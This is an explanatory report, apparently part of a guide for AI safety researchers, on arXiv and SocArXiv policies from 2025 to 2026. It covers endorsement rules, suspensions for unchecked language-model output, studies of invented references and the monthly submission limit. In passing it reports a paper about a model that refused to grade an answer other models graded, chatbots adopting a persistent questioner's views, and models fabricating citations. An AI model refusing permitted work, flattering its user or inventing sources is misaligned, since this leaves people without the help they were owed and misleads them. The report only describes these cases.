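The organisers say they ran several independent analyses to rule out large numbers of false positives before acting. Still, if a detector wrongly flags a paper, its author could now lose both the conference place and the arXiv posting. The NeurIPS figures also lend some support to arXiv's decision. If a conference with a stated AI policy and a fixed deadline attracts this many suspect position papers, an open repository that accepts submissions every day would probably attract more.

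### Other preprint servers

In November 2025, within a month of arXiv's announcement, SocArXiv paused new submissions about AI. SocArXiv is a preprint server for the social sciences and a possible alternative for governance papers that arXiv will not take. It accepts papers at any stage of publication, according to its *Moderation Policy*. Its director, Philip Cohen, later explained that for about three months moderators turned away papers that proposed or tested AI models, as well as theories about the future of AI. They made exceptions case by case for empirical social science, such as a study of how AI affects workers, and for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted.

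The pause was meant to relieve the moderators and to encourage people writing about AI to go elsewhere. SocArXiv, which is small compared with arXiv, accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than the year before, and Cohen reported that the rejection rate had also become much higher. Some of the people arXiv had just turned away may have been adding to the load, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish this.

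For people writing about the long-term risks of AI, SocArXiv's pause was broader than arXiv's rule. arXiv still accepted tests of language models and required peer review only for surveys and position papers. SocArXiv turned away both tests and theories, so for those three months neither server accepted unpublished arguments about future AI unless moderators made an exception.

A permanent policy followed on 8 March 2026. SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (2026) lets authors use language models for translation, copy-editing, data analysis and some preparatory work, provided they disclose it. They may not use generated text word for word, invent data about human subjects or list a model as a co-author. The policy also excludes some kinds of work regardless of whether a person or a model wrote them, including superficial "proposed framework" papers that make big claims, and overviews of earlier research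 that add nothing to scholarship. SocArXiv can make exceptions for peer-reviewed work and for papers whose authors appeal.

SocArXiv's policy is less restrictive than arXiv's because it excludes only superficial surveys. A substantial survey can be posted without passing peer review first. But a moderator then has to judge what is superficial, a task arXiv wanted to hand over to referees. SocArXiv also refuses to rely on automated detectors. Its moderators look for warning signs such as fanciful equations, many short sections full of bullet points, and sweeping new paradigms with little discussion of the theories they combine.

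Some of the warning signs, including "untestable claims without justification" and implausible assumptions without evidence, could count against honest work on AI safety. A paper about how a future AI system might deceive its makers has to make claims that nobody can test yet. Its author would need to justify each assumption carefully and connect the argument to existing social science, because SocArXiv now accepts only papers in that field. A technical survey of alignment methods would probably not qualify.

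Other preprint servers are adopting similar rules. engrXiv, which covers engineering, adapted SocArXiv's policy for its own *AI Policy* and waits longer before posting papers that show the warning signs. SocArXiv refers people with machine-written work to aiXiv, which accepts it, but researchers who wrote a position paper themselves have little reason to post it there.

Stanford Libraries responded to arXiv's rule by reminding Stanford authors that they could put surveys and position papers in the university's repository and get a DOI immediately. This makes a paper permanent and easy to cite, but does not put it in arXiv's mailings. Independent researchers have no such repository and would have to use a forum or a general server such as OSF, where Byrnes put his series.

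## 2004 to 2026: endorsement and the first-time author

A newcomer needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author before a moderator considers their first paper. For 22 years, most people at universities and research laboratories received theirs automatically. arXiv ended this practice in January 2026. Independent researchers usually had to find an endorser even before the change.

### Why arXiv asks for endorsements

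arXiv introduced endorsement on 17 January 2004. Like the computer science section's filter of 1998, it gave people at known institutions an easy route, but everybody else now had to persuade an existing author.

arXiv's reasons are mainly about cost. Endorsement keeps papers relevant to current research for much less money than peer review, which helps arXiv stay free for authors and readers. It also scales well, because people whose papers arXiv accepts can go on to endorse others. If staff had to vet every newcomer, arXiv would need more of them as submissions rose.

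Moderators also rely heavily on an author's record. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, recalled that the first users were professional researchers who risked their reputations with every paper. An established author whose earlier papers caused no trouble still usually gets the next one through unless something raises a concern, but "new authors get a closer look". An endorsement is a modest substitute for the record a newcomer lacks, since it means that someone with a record knows the newcomer or has seen the paper.

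### How a request works

arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page sets out the steps for mathematicians, and they are much the same elsewhere. The author starts a submission and selects a category. arXiv then emails the author an endorsement request, which the author forwards to a possible endorser. The request carries a six-character code. The endorser enters it on a form and states whether they wish to endorse the author. One positive answer is normally enough.

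arXiv recommends asking someone the author knows personally, such as a thesis supervisor. Failing that, the author can look up recent arXiv papers that their own paper cites. Each paper's abstract page has a link that shows which of its authors can endorse, and the submitter's email address is on the same page. The author may send a draft or a link to a scholarly profile along with the request. arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of people at once or to keep asking the same person.

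Endorser status is automatic, and staff cannot grant it on request. According to arXiv's support page *How do I become an endorser?*, a person typically needs between two and five papers that first became public on arXiv between three months and five years ago. They must also hold an endorsement for the area. The five-year limit excludes people who have stopped using arXiv, and the three-month minimum spares new authors from immediate endorsement requests. Eminence makes no difference, so a journal's editor-in-chief who never posts on arXiv cannot endorse anyone.

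The papers must also be linked to the endorser's arXiv account. When one co-author submits a joint paper, the others have to claim it before it counts toward their eligibility to endorse. A senior researcher whose students always upload the papers could have dozens on the site and still be unable to endorse. Claiming them is easy enough, but a newcomer seeking endorsement may need to suggest it.

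An endorser should either know the author or see the paper, and should make sure that the paper suits the subject area, but does not have to read it in detail or check that it is correct. arXiv tells endorsers not to endorse people who don't know the basic facts of the field, or whose work has no connection with current research. Judging whether a conceptual safety paper has that connection requires knowing the safety literature, so someone whose work the paper cites is a better choice than an equally qualified stranger who works on databases.

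### Negative votes

An endorser who is unsure can simply ignore the request, which arXiv treats as abstaining. But someone who decides against an author is supposed to say so on the form, and arXiv records the answer as a negative vote. An older version of the rules stated that positive votes had to outnumber negative ones:

positive endorsements − negative endorsements > 0

Under this formula, an author with one positive and one negative vote would need a second positive vote. The current rules still allow negative votes, but the only stated requirement is at least one positive endorsement, so it is unclear how much a single negative vote now matters.

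arXiv keeps each vote, and any comments, between the endorser and its administrators. An author who has asked only one person may be able to guess the answer, while an author who has asked several usually cannot tell who voted against them. That is a good reason to approach people likely to understand the work and to avoid asking everyone who qualifies. The privacy also means that endorsers do not stake their public reputation on the people they endorse, though arXiv can suspend their ability to endorse.

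### Whether one endorsement covers all of computer science

An endorsement covers a whole endorsement domain, which is a group of related categories. Most of arXiv's large subject areas are each a single domain. The main exception is the general physics archive, where each subject class is its own domain.

Computer science appears to follow the usual pattern. *Public ML Community Post* asks for a cs.AI endorsement on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It lists the requirement for endorsers as three papers in any computer science category. Several other cs.AI requests list the same requirement, probably because their authors copied it from arXiv's email. An endorsement for cs.AI should therefore also cover cs.LG, cs.CL, cs.CR and cs.CY, so an author who later moves from interpretability to AI governance would not need a new one.

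Some newcomers describe the endorsement rule too narrowly. One asked for an endorser who had already posted in cs.AI, and another asked for authors in cs.AI or "neighboring" categories. Both ruled out people who could have helped, such as a security researcher with three papers in cs.CR.

The shared domain is limited to computer science. A newcomer who chose stat.ML rather than cs.LG as a paper's primary category would probably need an endorsement for statistics. An economist with papers in arXiv's economics section would count as a newcomer in cs.CY.

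arXiv's rule also requires all three of the endorser's papers to be more than three months old, though *Public ML Community Post* says that only at least one must be. A researcher with papers from March 2022, June 2024 and October 2026 therefore cannot endorse anyone in December 2026, because the newest paper does not count yet. They will qualify in January 2027 but lose the status in March, when the oldest paper passes five years, unless they have posted another by the end of 2026.

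### The change of January 2026

On 21 January 2026 arXiv stopped letting first-time submitters qualify with an institutional email address alone. Before then, an address at a reputable academic or research institution was enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026), a news site for librarians. Jones (2026) reports in *Science* that first-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field. People who had already posted in the same section are exempt.

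arXiv had changed the rule for mathematics first, and its mathematics page gives more detail. A mathematician can still get an automatic endorsement by meeting two conditions: an institutional email address, and a claimed paper that a co-author submitted. Neither is enough alone. Computer science newcomers can probably expect the same treatment. Older instructions are still in circulation, including on arXiv's own site, and they give the impression that a university address will usually do.

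Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam who chaired arXiv's Editorial Advisory Council until his death in July 2026, told Jones that the rule was a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions, a large fraction of them AI-generated. He said it was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from trying to start something by "sending some rubbish to arXiv".

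An institutional email address was a poor filter against this group because it proves only that a person studies or works somewhere, and a first-year undergraduate with a chatbot has one just as a professor does. A student who did the work can easily ask a lecturer to vouch for the paper, but asking is awkward for a student who didn't.

The endorsement rule is weaker against deliberate fraud. Someone who sells fake papers needs only one willing endorser to submit to the whole domain. arXiv can revoke endorsements, but only after it notices the problem.

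Submissions kept growing after the change. arXiv received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), and about 42,000 in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth might have been faster under the old rule. Boboris also describes a sharp increase in the number of papers each author submits. Endorsement cannot limit this, because an author needs it only once per domain. arXiv later turned to suspensions and a monthly submission limit for authors who were already endorsed.

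### Three newcomers

How much the endorsement rule matters depends mostly on whom the newcomer already knows.

| Newcomer | Before 21 January 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student whose supervisor posts on arXiv | University address usually enough | Supervisor endorses, or the student qualifies through a claimed joint paper |
| Fellow in a safety training programme | Depended on the fellow's email address | Mentor endorses |
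| Independent researcher with no contacts | Had to find an endorser | Still has to find one |

Getting an endorsement from a supervisor takes a doctoral student a few minutes. The supervisor knows the student and has probably read the paper, and so doesn't need to check anything further. If the student has already co-authored a paper that someone else in the group submitted, claiming authorship of it on arXiv may remove the need to ask for an endorsement.

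Students outside computer science could have more trouble. A doctoral student in law or philosophy who writes about AI governance may have a supervisor who has never used arXiv. Until January 2026, a university email address was usually enough to submit to cs.CY, but the student now needs an endorser from computer science, perhaps in another department. First-time authors at think tanks and government bodies are in a similar position if their colleagues publish reports elsewhere. Among AI safety authors, the change probably most affected people like these, who belong to a recognised institution but have no link to arXiv.

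The fellow is on a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for a few months. Some fellows come from universities and have an institutional address, while others have left jobs in unrelated fields. The mentor can usually endorse a fellow if the mentor has enough recent arXiv papers and has claimed authorship of them. A mentor who publishes mainly on forums or a company website may not qualify.

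If the fellow and mentor write a paper together, the mentor may find it quicker to submit it, since the mentor already has an endorsement. But a fellow without an institutional address would then leave the programme without an endorsement and would have to find an endorser for the next paper. If the mentor instead endorses the fellow and lets the fellow submit, the fellow can keep submitting to computer science after the programme ends.

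Independent researchers have no supervisor or mentor to ask for an endorsement. In principle, the January change did not affect them, because they had no institutional email address for arXiv to accept. But it may have made endorsers harder to reach, since more people now have to ask them. Independent researchers usually either email researchers whose work they cite or ask in public.

### Asking strangers

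Public requests for endorsement appear on LessWrong, the Hugging Face forum and OpenAI's developer forum. They tend to include a summary of the paper, the code, and an assurance that endorsing takes less than a minute. Many are for cs.AI, and some concern AI safety.

The quality of the work seems to vary widely. One author offered a test of whether language models know when they are wrong, run on eight models and a comparison group of 69 people, with all code and data public. Another had three papers on language model security, including one about a model that refused to grade an answer that seven others agreed to grade. This second author described correcting an early estimate of how often the model refused, which is a good sign, but the message had a blank where it should have named the recipient's own work.

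A request for endorsement on LessWrong concerned a paper whose author had questioned three chatbots at length until all of them put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 55% or more, and had treated their agreement as a finding. LessWrong had rejected the paper, and the author thought arXiv was the right place for it. An endorser would have reason to hesitate, because language models often adopt the view of a persistent questioner, so their agreement may reflect the questioning more than the risk.

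An endorser who does not know the submitter has to look at the paper to judge whether it is good, although one author wrongly told readers that an endorser need not read it at all. This is unpaid work for a stranger, and it brings no public credit. Some people who reply to requests for endorsement cannot help. On Hugging Face, one reader offered encouragement but had only an old arXiv paper, and said this was the second such request that day.

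Having a paper accepted elsewhere does not exempt a first-time author from needing an endorsement. A high-school student whose two papers had been accepted for a programme at AAAI, a large AI conference, still had to ask the forum for an endorser. Since October 2025, an independent researcher with a position paper has needed both peer review of the paper and an endorsement as an author.

### How one endorser decides

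Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, receives many requests from strangers, and more since generative AI became common. He has published a protocol with three steps, all of which an author must pass:

1. The author sends a link to a LinkedIn profile with the site's identity verification badge.
2. The author sends a complete draft as a PDF, since a title or abstract is not enough.
3. Monperrus runs the draft through an automated AI review, which checks its basic soundness, its clarity and whether it suits the subject area.

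He then replies with a decision. His reasons are that a bad endorsement harms arXiv and that he cannot otherwise tell a real researcher from a fake account or a bot.

This is much stricter than arXiv's own standard. arXiv would be satisfied if he looked over the paper and found it appropriate, but he also wants proof of identity and a check that the paper is sound. The LinkedIn badge shows that a person is real, which helps against bots, but not that they know anything about the subject. Requiring it also excludes people who prefer not to use LinkedIn.

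The AI review is harder to assess, because Monperrus does not name the system or say how often it is wrong. It could well catch a paper with no method or with contradictory results. It seems less suited to a conceptual safety paper, whose value may lie in an argument unlike anything in the model's training data. arXiv asks endorsers to keep drafts confidential, so the choice of AI service matters. Authors do know in advance that he will use one.

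A strict public protocol may still be better for an outsider than the usual alternative, an email that nobody answers. Monperrus does not require an introduction, a degree or an employer. If a few dozen safety researchers published similar protocols, perhaps with a person skimming the paper instead of an AI reviewing it, independent authors would have much less need to ask for endorsement on forums.

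### Does the rule shut out outsiders?

Critics object that endorsement tests whom a person knows. *Open Letter* (2026), published by an independent researcher that April, argues that a neutral rule can still harm some groups disproportionately. In January, the researcher had disclosed a disability to arXiv's support staff and asked for an accommodation. Staff replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that they kept no list of potential endorsers beyond what the site provides. The letter argues that the refusal violated US disability law, which the researcher believed applied because Cornell ran arXiv and receives federal money.

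The legal claim is one person's view, and arXiv's separation from Cornell in July 2026 removed part of its basis. The practical complaint does not depend on the legal claim. People who find it hard to approach strangers, or who live far from any research community, find it harder to get an endorsement for work of the same quality. The exchange ran from 11 to 16 January, just before the new rule took effect, so the obstacle existed before the change.

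Under the letter's proposal, arXiv would accept such papers provisionally and keep them frozen until someone inside the organisation had reviewed them. This would help people without contacts, but arXiv would have to do the reviewing that endorsement was designed to avoid. According to Boboris, staff and moderators were already dealing with almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, more than one for every five submissions. Anyone could also add to the queue by submitting a paper written with a chatbot. A smaller version might work, such as a panel of volunteer endorsers for people who can show that several suitable authors did not reply to their requests for endorsement.

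The case for the rule is that it requires very little. One person's endorsement covers all of a newcomer's computer science submissions, and the endorser does not have to agree with the paper or check its results. The computer science section takes in so many papers each year that many thousands of authors must qualify as endorsers. arXiv also points out that people who fail to get an endorsement can post their work on their own websites or submit it to journals.

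On Hacker News, the commenter mindcrime supported arXiv's reasons but was distressed by how much harder a first submission would become for independent researchers. Mindcrime concluded that the change was probably worth it, though this was "small comfort" to the people scrambling for an endorsement. The sympathy is reasonable, but the new rule mainly removed a privilege that independent researchers never had.

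The defence is convincing for someone with a clear experiment, a readable draft and a reference list full of active arXiv authors. A few well-chosen emails give that person a fair chance of a reply. The defence is less convincing for someone with a conceptual paper, because fewer endorsers can judge it quickly and a busy researcher may not want to vouch for an unfamiliar argument about future AI. Moderators are also more likely to refuse conceptual papers, so an author could spend weeks finding an endorser and still fail to get the paper onto arXiv.

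### How many people it turns away

No published figure seems to exist for how many people seek an endorsement and fail to get one, before or after January 2026. Forum posts are a poor guide because they come mostly from people who had no private contact to ask, and the posters seldom report what happened afterwards. Total submissions do not help either, because they mix first-time authors with people who have been posting for decades. People who read the rule and give up before starting a submission leave no record.

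arXiv could answer most of the question from its own records. It issues a code for every request and records each vote, so it could report what share of codes lead to an endorsement within, say, three months. Separate figures for people with and without an institutional address would show whether independent researchers fare worse, and figures from before and after 21 January would show what the new rule changed. arXiv could publish these totals without revealing who had endorsed whom. They would still not show how many of the unsuccessful papers were any good, which somebody would have to judge by reading a sample.

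## May to October 2026: one-year suspensions and a limit of two papers a month

In 2026 arXiv also introduced two rules that apply to everyone, including endorsed authors. Since May, arXiv can suspend an author from submitting for a year if a paper shows that nobody checked a language model's output. Since 1 October, each person may submit at most two new papers per calendar month.

### What gets an author suspended

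Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty on X. arXiv already held authors responsible for everything in their papers, including text from a language model, but it had not said what would happen to authors who didn't check that text. According to 404 Media, Dietterich wrote that if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

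His examples were hallucinated references, which a language model has made up, and remarks that the model addressed to its user and the author forgot to delete, such as an offer to revise a summary or an instruction to replace the figures in a table with real ones from the experiment. The instruction is far worse than the offer, because it suggests that the reported results are invented.

In both cases arXiv doesn't have to determine whether a person or a model wrote the prose, which is hard to do. Authors may use language models if they report any significant use, so a paper that a model drafted and a person properly checked breaks no rule.

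References that are only partly wrong are harder to judge. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to nonexistent papers from references that get the authors, year or other details of a real paper wrong. It cites an analysis of 100 hallucinated references in NeurIPS papers. All 100 had several details wrong, and 66 were complete fabrications. People got years and initials wrong long before chatbots existed, so a single mistake of that kind is weak evidence of hallucination and much less suspicious than a real title with three invented authors.

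Software that searches for signs of AI-written text could also flag AI safety papers by mistake, because they often quote model output. A study of fabricated citations has to show some, and a transcript in an appendix may well include a chatbot's offers of help. A person who looked at the passage would quickly see that it was a quotation.

### From a flag to reinstatement

arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can file a complaint under its code of conduct about a paper that is already public, according to CERN Courier (2026). Staff then have to judge each case and answer any appeal, as Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, points out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

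Dietterich said that after the one-year suspension, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept any later paper before the author can submit it to arXiv. Two months later, Sigurðsson described a milder policy to CERN Courier. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv imposes the peer-review condition "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension. It typically lifts the condition after three peer-reviewed papers.

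Even the milder version could keep someone from posting preprints for much longer than a year. An author suspended in June 2026 could return in June 2027 but might then need three acceptances, each after months of review. Journals may refuse to send conceptual papers about future AI to referees, so the condition could last indefinitely for someone who writes them.

arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. A mentor who lets a trainee compile the references, and does not check them, therefore risks a year's suspension along with the trainee. arXiv makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members. It would leave the main sanction to the collaboration, though it would flag the person who submitted the paper for close inspection and might suspend them. Sigurðsson said there had been several cases in which a member posted without the collaboration's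 clearance, or a complete outsider added its name. Adding an author without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally report to the institutions concerned.

### How common invented references are

Richardson thought the penalty "undoubtedly follows" from a study that Ginsparg co-wrote. That study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, the social science repository SSRN and the journal article archive PubMed Central.

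They searched for each title in an index built from two large research catalogues and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and corrected titles that the software had misread. That left 1.54% unmatched, and a Google Scholar search found some of those.

An unmatched reference is not necessarily invented, because catalogues have gaps and software makes mistakes. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as the normal error rate and attributed only the excess to language models:

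estimated invented share = unmatched share − normal unmatched share

The method estimates how many references are invented without identifying which ones. The table gives the results for August 2025.

| Collection | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

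The estimate for 2025 is 146,932 invented references. Almost two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, whose articles have passed peer review, although Times Higher Education attributed all 146,932 to preprints. About one arXiv reference in 250 was invented. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, well after ChatGPT appeared, perhaps because by then people were using language models to find sources as well as to polish text.

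The invented references were spread over many papers, usually with only a few in each. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which some references, but no more than a tenth, were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points. The share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. At arXiv's volume in the autumn of 2025, 3.6 points would be about 1,000 papers a month.

Most authors who could face the penalty have therefore probably written a fairly ordinary paper with one or two references that nobody looked up. Such a reference proves carelessness about the bibliography and is a fair reason to doubt the rest of the paper, but it does not prove that nobody checked the experiments. Dietterich's conclusion that nothing in the paper can be trusted goes further than the evidence in these cases, though it fits a paper with a table of placeholder numbers much better.

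Inexperienced authors were more likely to cite papers that do not exist. Last authors of arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors of similar papers without invented references. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references. If arXiv enforced the penalty evenly, newcomers and independent researchers would probably receive more than their share of suspensions.

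Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had refused. Elazar and Antoniak had requested this kind of data for their work on surveys, without success. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in refused manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators do not routinely check bibliographies, so they probably refused these papers for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through moderation.

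Peer review did little better. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. arXiv's peer-review condition for suspended authors will slow them down, but it does not ensure that anybody checks their references.

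### Whether arXiv can enforce the penalty

Richardson supports the aim of the penalty but doubts that arXiv can apply it. If arXiv pursued every paper with an invented reference, staff would have to judge thousands of cases a year, plus appeals. If it pursued only a few, careless authors would have little reason to change. Some researchers thought a year was too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the penalty because she saw it as aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale.

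Sigurðsson's explanation supports Abalkina. In remarks quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day, he said the added consequences were largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from sending terrible papers again and again. A low detection rate matters less for this purpose, because the risk increases with each careless paper:

chance of being caught at least once = 1 − (1 − chance per paper)^(number of papers)

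If arXiv caught one careless paper in ten, someone who submitted one such paper would have a 10% chance of suspension, and someone who submitted ten would have a 65% chance. A suspension also saves moderators from reading that person's submissions for a year. Richardson is probably right that the penalty won't do much about the occasional invented reference, but it could remove some of the worst repeat submitters.

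arXiv could catch more with automatic checks, such as a title search like the one in the study, before it posts a paper. But such a search also misses some real works, so a person would have to check the results. Safety papers might produce many of these false alarms, since they often cite forum posts and reports on company websites. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are plenty of possible tools. The work is in testing and installing them, and they soon go out of date because AI models change and users react to whatever arXiv does.

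No count of suspensions seems to be public, so it is not yet clear how strictly arXiv applies the penalty or whether it has suspended any safety researchers.

### The October limit

A paper can have accurate references and still be barely worth moderating. When arXiv announced its 1 October limit, it complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written manuscripts, according to Gault (2026) in 404 Media. Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went well beyond it. arXiv set a formal limit because AI tools had removed the practical one.

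Each submitter may now send two new papers per calendar month and have three active at once. theHigherGeometer (2026), who summarised arXiv's answers to common questions on the social network Mastodon, notes that the cap of three has existed since 2024. arXiv adds up a person's submissions over all its categories, so an author cannot send two papers to cs.LG and two more to cs.CY. It counts them as follows:

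| What happens | Does it use one of the two places? |
|---|---|
| The author submits a new paper, in any category | Yes |
| arXiv refuses the paper | Yes |
| The author withdraws the paper before announcement | No |
| A co-author submits a joint paper | No |
| The author posts a new version of an existing paper | No |

The day after the announcement, the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) was unsure whether new versions of papers counted toward the monthly limit. A separate arXiv rule limits authors to one replacement a week once a paper has reached its fifth version.

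The cap of three active papers matters mainly when moderation is slow. Active papers are presumably those that arXiv has neither announced nor refused. An author with two papers still on hold from October could then send only one in November until arXiv announced or refused one of the earlier two. This is most likely in cs.CY, where waits are long.

### How fast submissions grew

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The number roughly doubled over eight years and then again over two, which means that annual growth rose from about 10% to about 40%.

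Two accounts of the announcement also disagree about how much submissions had grown. Gault writes that submissions in computer science had grown sixfold in two years. Avasthi (2026), writing the day after the announcement, gives the growth as "more than sixfold" and for cs.AI only.

The sixfold increase cannot apply to computer science as a whole. The section was already receiving roughly 9,000 papers a month in 2024, and six times that would be about 54,000, but arXiv received only about 40,000 in all fields in September 2026. The figure must refer to something smaller, most likely cs.AI.

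Public listings do not show sixfold growth in cs.AI either. Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, compared the number of papers in each category, including cross-lists, over the first nine months of each year (Contaldi 2026). The last column of the table shows the two years' growth combined.

| Papers | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | 2026 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of arXiv | 16.9% | 30.4% | 1.5 times |
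| Computer science | 23.9% | 33.0% | 1.6 times |
| cs.AI | 40.5% | 42.7% | 2.0 times |
| cs.LG | 20.0% | 25.3% | 1.5 times |
| cs.CL | 21.0% | 19.2% | 1.4 times |
| Mathematics | 6.1% | 43.6% | 1.5 times |

Cross-lists may explain some of the difference. Many cs.AI papers have another primary category, and if their number grew slowly, the cs.AI total would have grown more slowly than the number of papers with cs.AI as their primary category. A count of submissions would also include refused papers, which never appear in the listings. The doubling is more useful to a reader deciding whether to follow cs.AI, because it describes what appears there.

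Growth was most abrupt in mathematics, where few papers are listed in the AI categories. The number of mathematics papers without a computer science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Contaldi found that growth outside computer science sped up sharply around February 2026, a few months after the release of AI models that can work on their own for long periods. cs.AI and cs.CL kept growing without a similar acceleration. arXiv thus introduced the limit largely because of AI's effect on other fields, but it also applies to AI safety authors.

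### Five papers from one safety group

Suppose a small safety group has finished five papers and its director always does the submitting. The director can send two in October, two in November and the last in December. In general:

months needed = submissions ÷ (2 × number of submitters), rounded up

At two papers a month, one submitter needs three calendar months to submit five papers. The wait can be little more than 31 days if the director submits on 31 October, in November and on 1 December, and earlier papers clear moderation in time. If arXiv refuses two of the papers and the director sends replacements as new submissions, the total rises to seven and submission takes a fourth month.

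A group with five papers could submit them all on the same afternoon through three endorsed co-authors, because the two-paper limit applies to each submitter. arXiv expects groups to do this, and its FAQ advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, according to Avasthi. telescoper predicted that large collaborations would get round the limit in the same way.

Training programmes have to plan for the monthly limit more carefully, because a whole cohort tends to finish at once, often just before a conference deadline. If 30 projects end in the same month and one organiser submits all the papers, the last goes out in the fifteenth month, whereas if each fellow submits one, they can all go out on the same day. This also saves mentors from using their own two monthly submissions on fellows' work. The fellows need endorsements first, so it helps if a mentor arranges these early in the programme.

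An independent researcher who works alone has no co-authors to share the submitting with. Two papers a month is still far more than most people can write without AI, so the limit rarely matters until a paper is refused, which is more likely for conceptual papers. A refusal uses up half of the month's allowance, which is a reason to have someone experienced read a doubtful paper before it is submitted.

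### Research by AI agents

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do much of the work of producing a paper. Contaldi used one, Claude Opus 5.5, for his study of arXiv's growth. It retrieved the data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote a complete draft in about 3.75 hours. It used tools 176 times, and Contaldi stepped in about 60 times. He estimated that the same analysis would have taken at least a working week without the agent.

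At that rate, one person could direct the drafting of two papers, the monthly limit, in a single working day. Some projects would take longer, since this one needed only public data and no laboratory or human participants. Checking also takes longer than drafting, and Contaldi, who began on 22 October, dated the paper 27 October. But many AI safety experiments need only a computer and access to a model, so a team that runs agents overnight could easily have more results than its members are allowed to submit.

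arXiv does not accept an AI model as an author, so running more agents does not give a team more places. It can add human submitters, wait, or put several results into one paper. The last option may often improve the work. Ten tests of the same behaviour in ten models are probably more useful together than as ten short papers, and a group that tests every new model could add the results to an existing paper as new versions, which do not count toward the limit. Combining work is less suitable for unrelated findings, or when one of them is urgent and the others are unfinished.

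The May penalty makes such work riskier. If an agent compiles a bibliography and nobody checks it, one invented reference could lead to a year's suspension for every author. Sharing out submissions within a group to get round the October limit does not reduce this risk, because arXiv holds all co-authors responsible, whoever submitted the paper.

### The dispute over limiting everyone

Dietterich, who by October chaired arXiv's Editorial Advisory Council, defended the limit in a statement quoted by Gault. He said a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, and that other people's good papers "can be delayed for days or weeks as a result".

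Avasthi, an advocate of open science, replied that if a few authors cause the problem, arXiv should act against them. A paper mill can get around the limit by rotating submitters as easily as a research group can. The limit also affects a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, and a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. Refusals count toward the limit, though early withdrawals do not, so authors have a reason to hold back unusual work that a moderator might refuse.

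Avasthi is right that the limit is poorly targeted, though most of the examples are mild hardships. The laboratory can ask a second author to submit the third paper. The student may have to wait until the next month, but that is seldom serious. The effect on unusual work is more worrying because nobody can count the papers that researchers never submit.

Contaldi compared mathematics papers from September 2025 and September 2026 and found that 67% of the growth in papers came from a larger number of authors, 18% from higher output per author and 15% from smaller teams. The number of people with more than five papers in the month rose from 3 to 53, but their papers were a small part of the increase.

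These results are consistent with what Dietterich said about moderators' time and low-quality papers. Contaldi could see only the papers arXiv had posted, and the worst submissions are refused. A few people could account for much of the moderators' work without adding many papers to the site. arXiv could settle this by publishing how many refused papers came from people who submitted more than two in a month.

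Avasthi also objects to the idea behind the limit. On this view, arXiv has set the pace of science by the number of hours its volunteers can give, when it should be using AI to speed up moderation. Submissions that link to their data, code and a record of how AI was used could go through quickly, while the rest waited for closer inspection. Avasthi believes machines are already better than tired volunteers at checking whether statistics match the data and whether methods support the claims. (The post itself is partly machine-made: Avasthi had Claude organise a set of grievances and then revised the draft.)

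This system would be attractive for experimental safety papers. An evaluation of a language model usually comes with code and logs, which honest authors could easily attach. Conceptual and governance papers often have no data to attach, so they would join the slow queue, where many of them already are. AI agents can also produce large amounts of code and logs, which weakens the claim that such a trail would be hard to fake. arXiv might still do well to try the system alongside the limit.

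Avasthi also complains that arXiv now asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", whereas preprints let researchers share small results, such as a failed experiment or a single figure, before they amount to a paper. Safety researchers can work around this more easily than most, because they can post early results on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum and save arXiv for the finished paper.

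arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it works out best practice for authors who use AI and improves its own tools. According to Avasthi, it has promised to monitor and adjust the limit but has given no criteria for lifting it. The limit at least treats all subjects alike, unlike SocArXiv's pause on papers about AI, which was much harder on people who write about AI risk.

### Submissions in October

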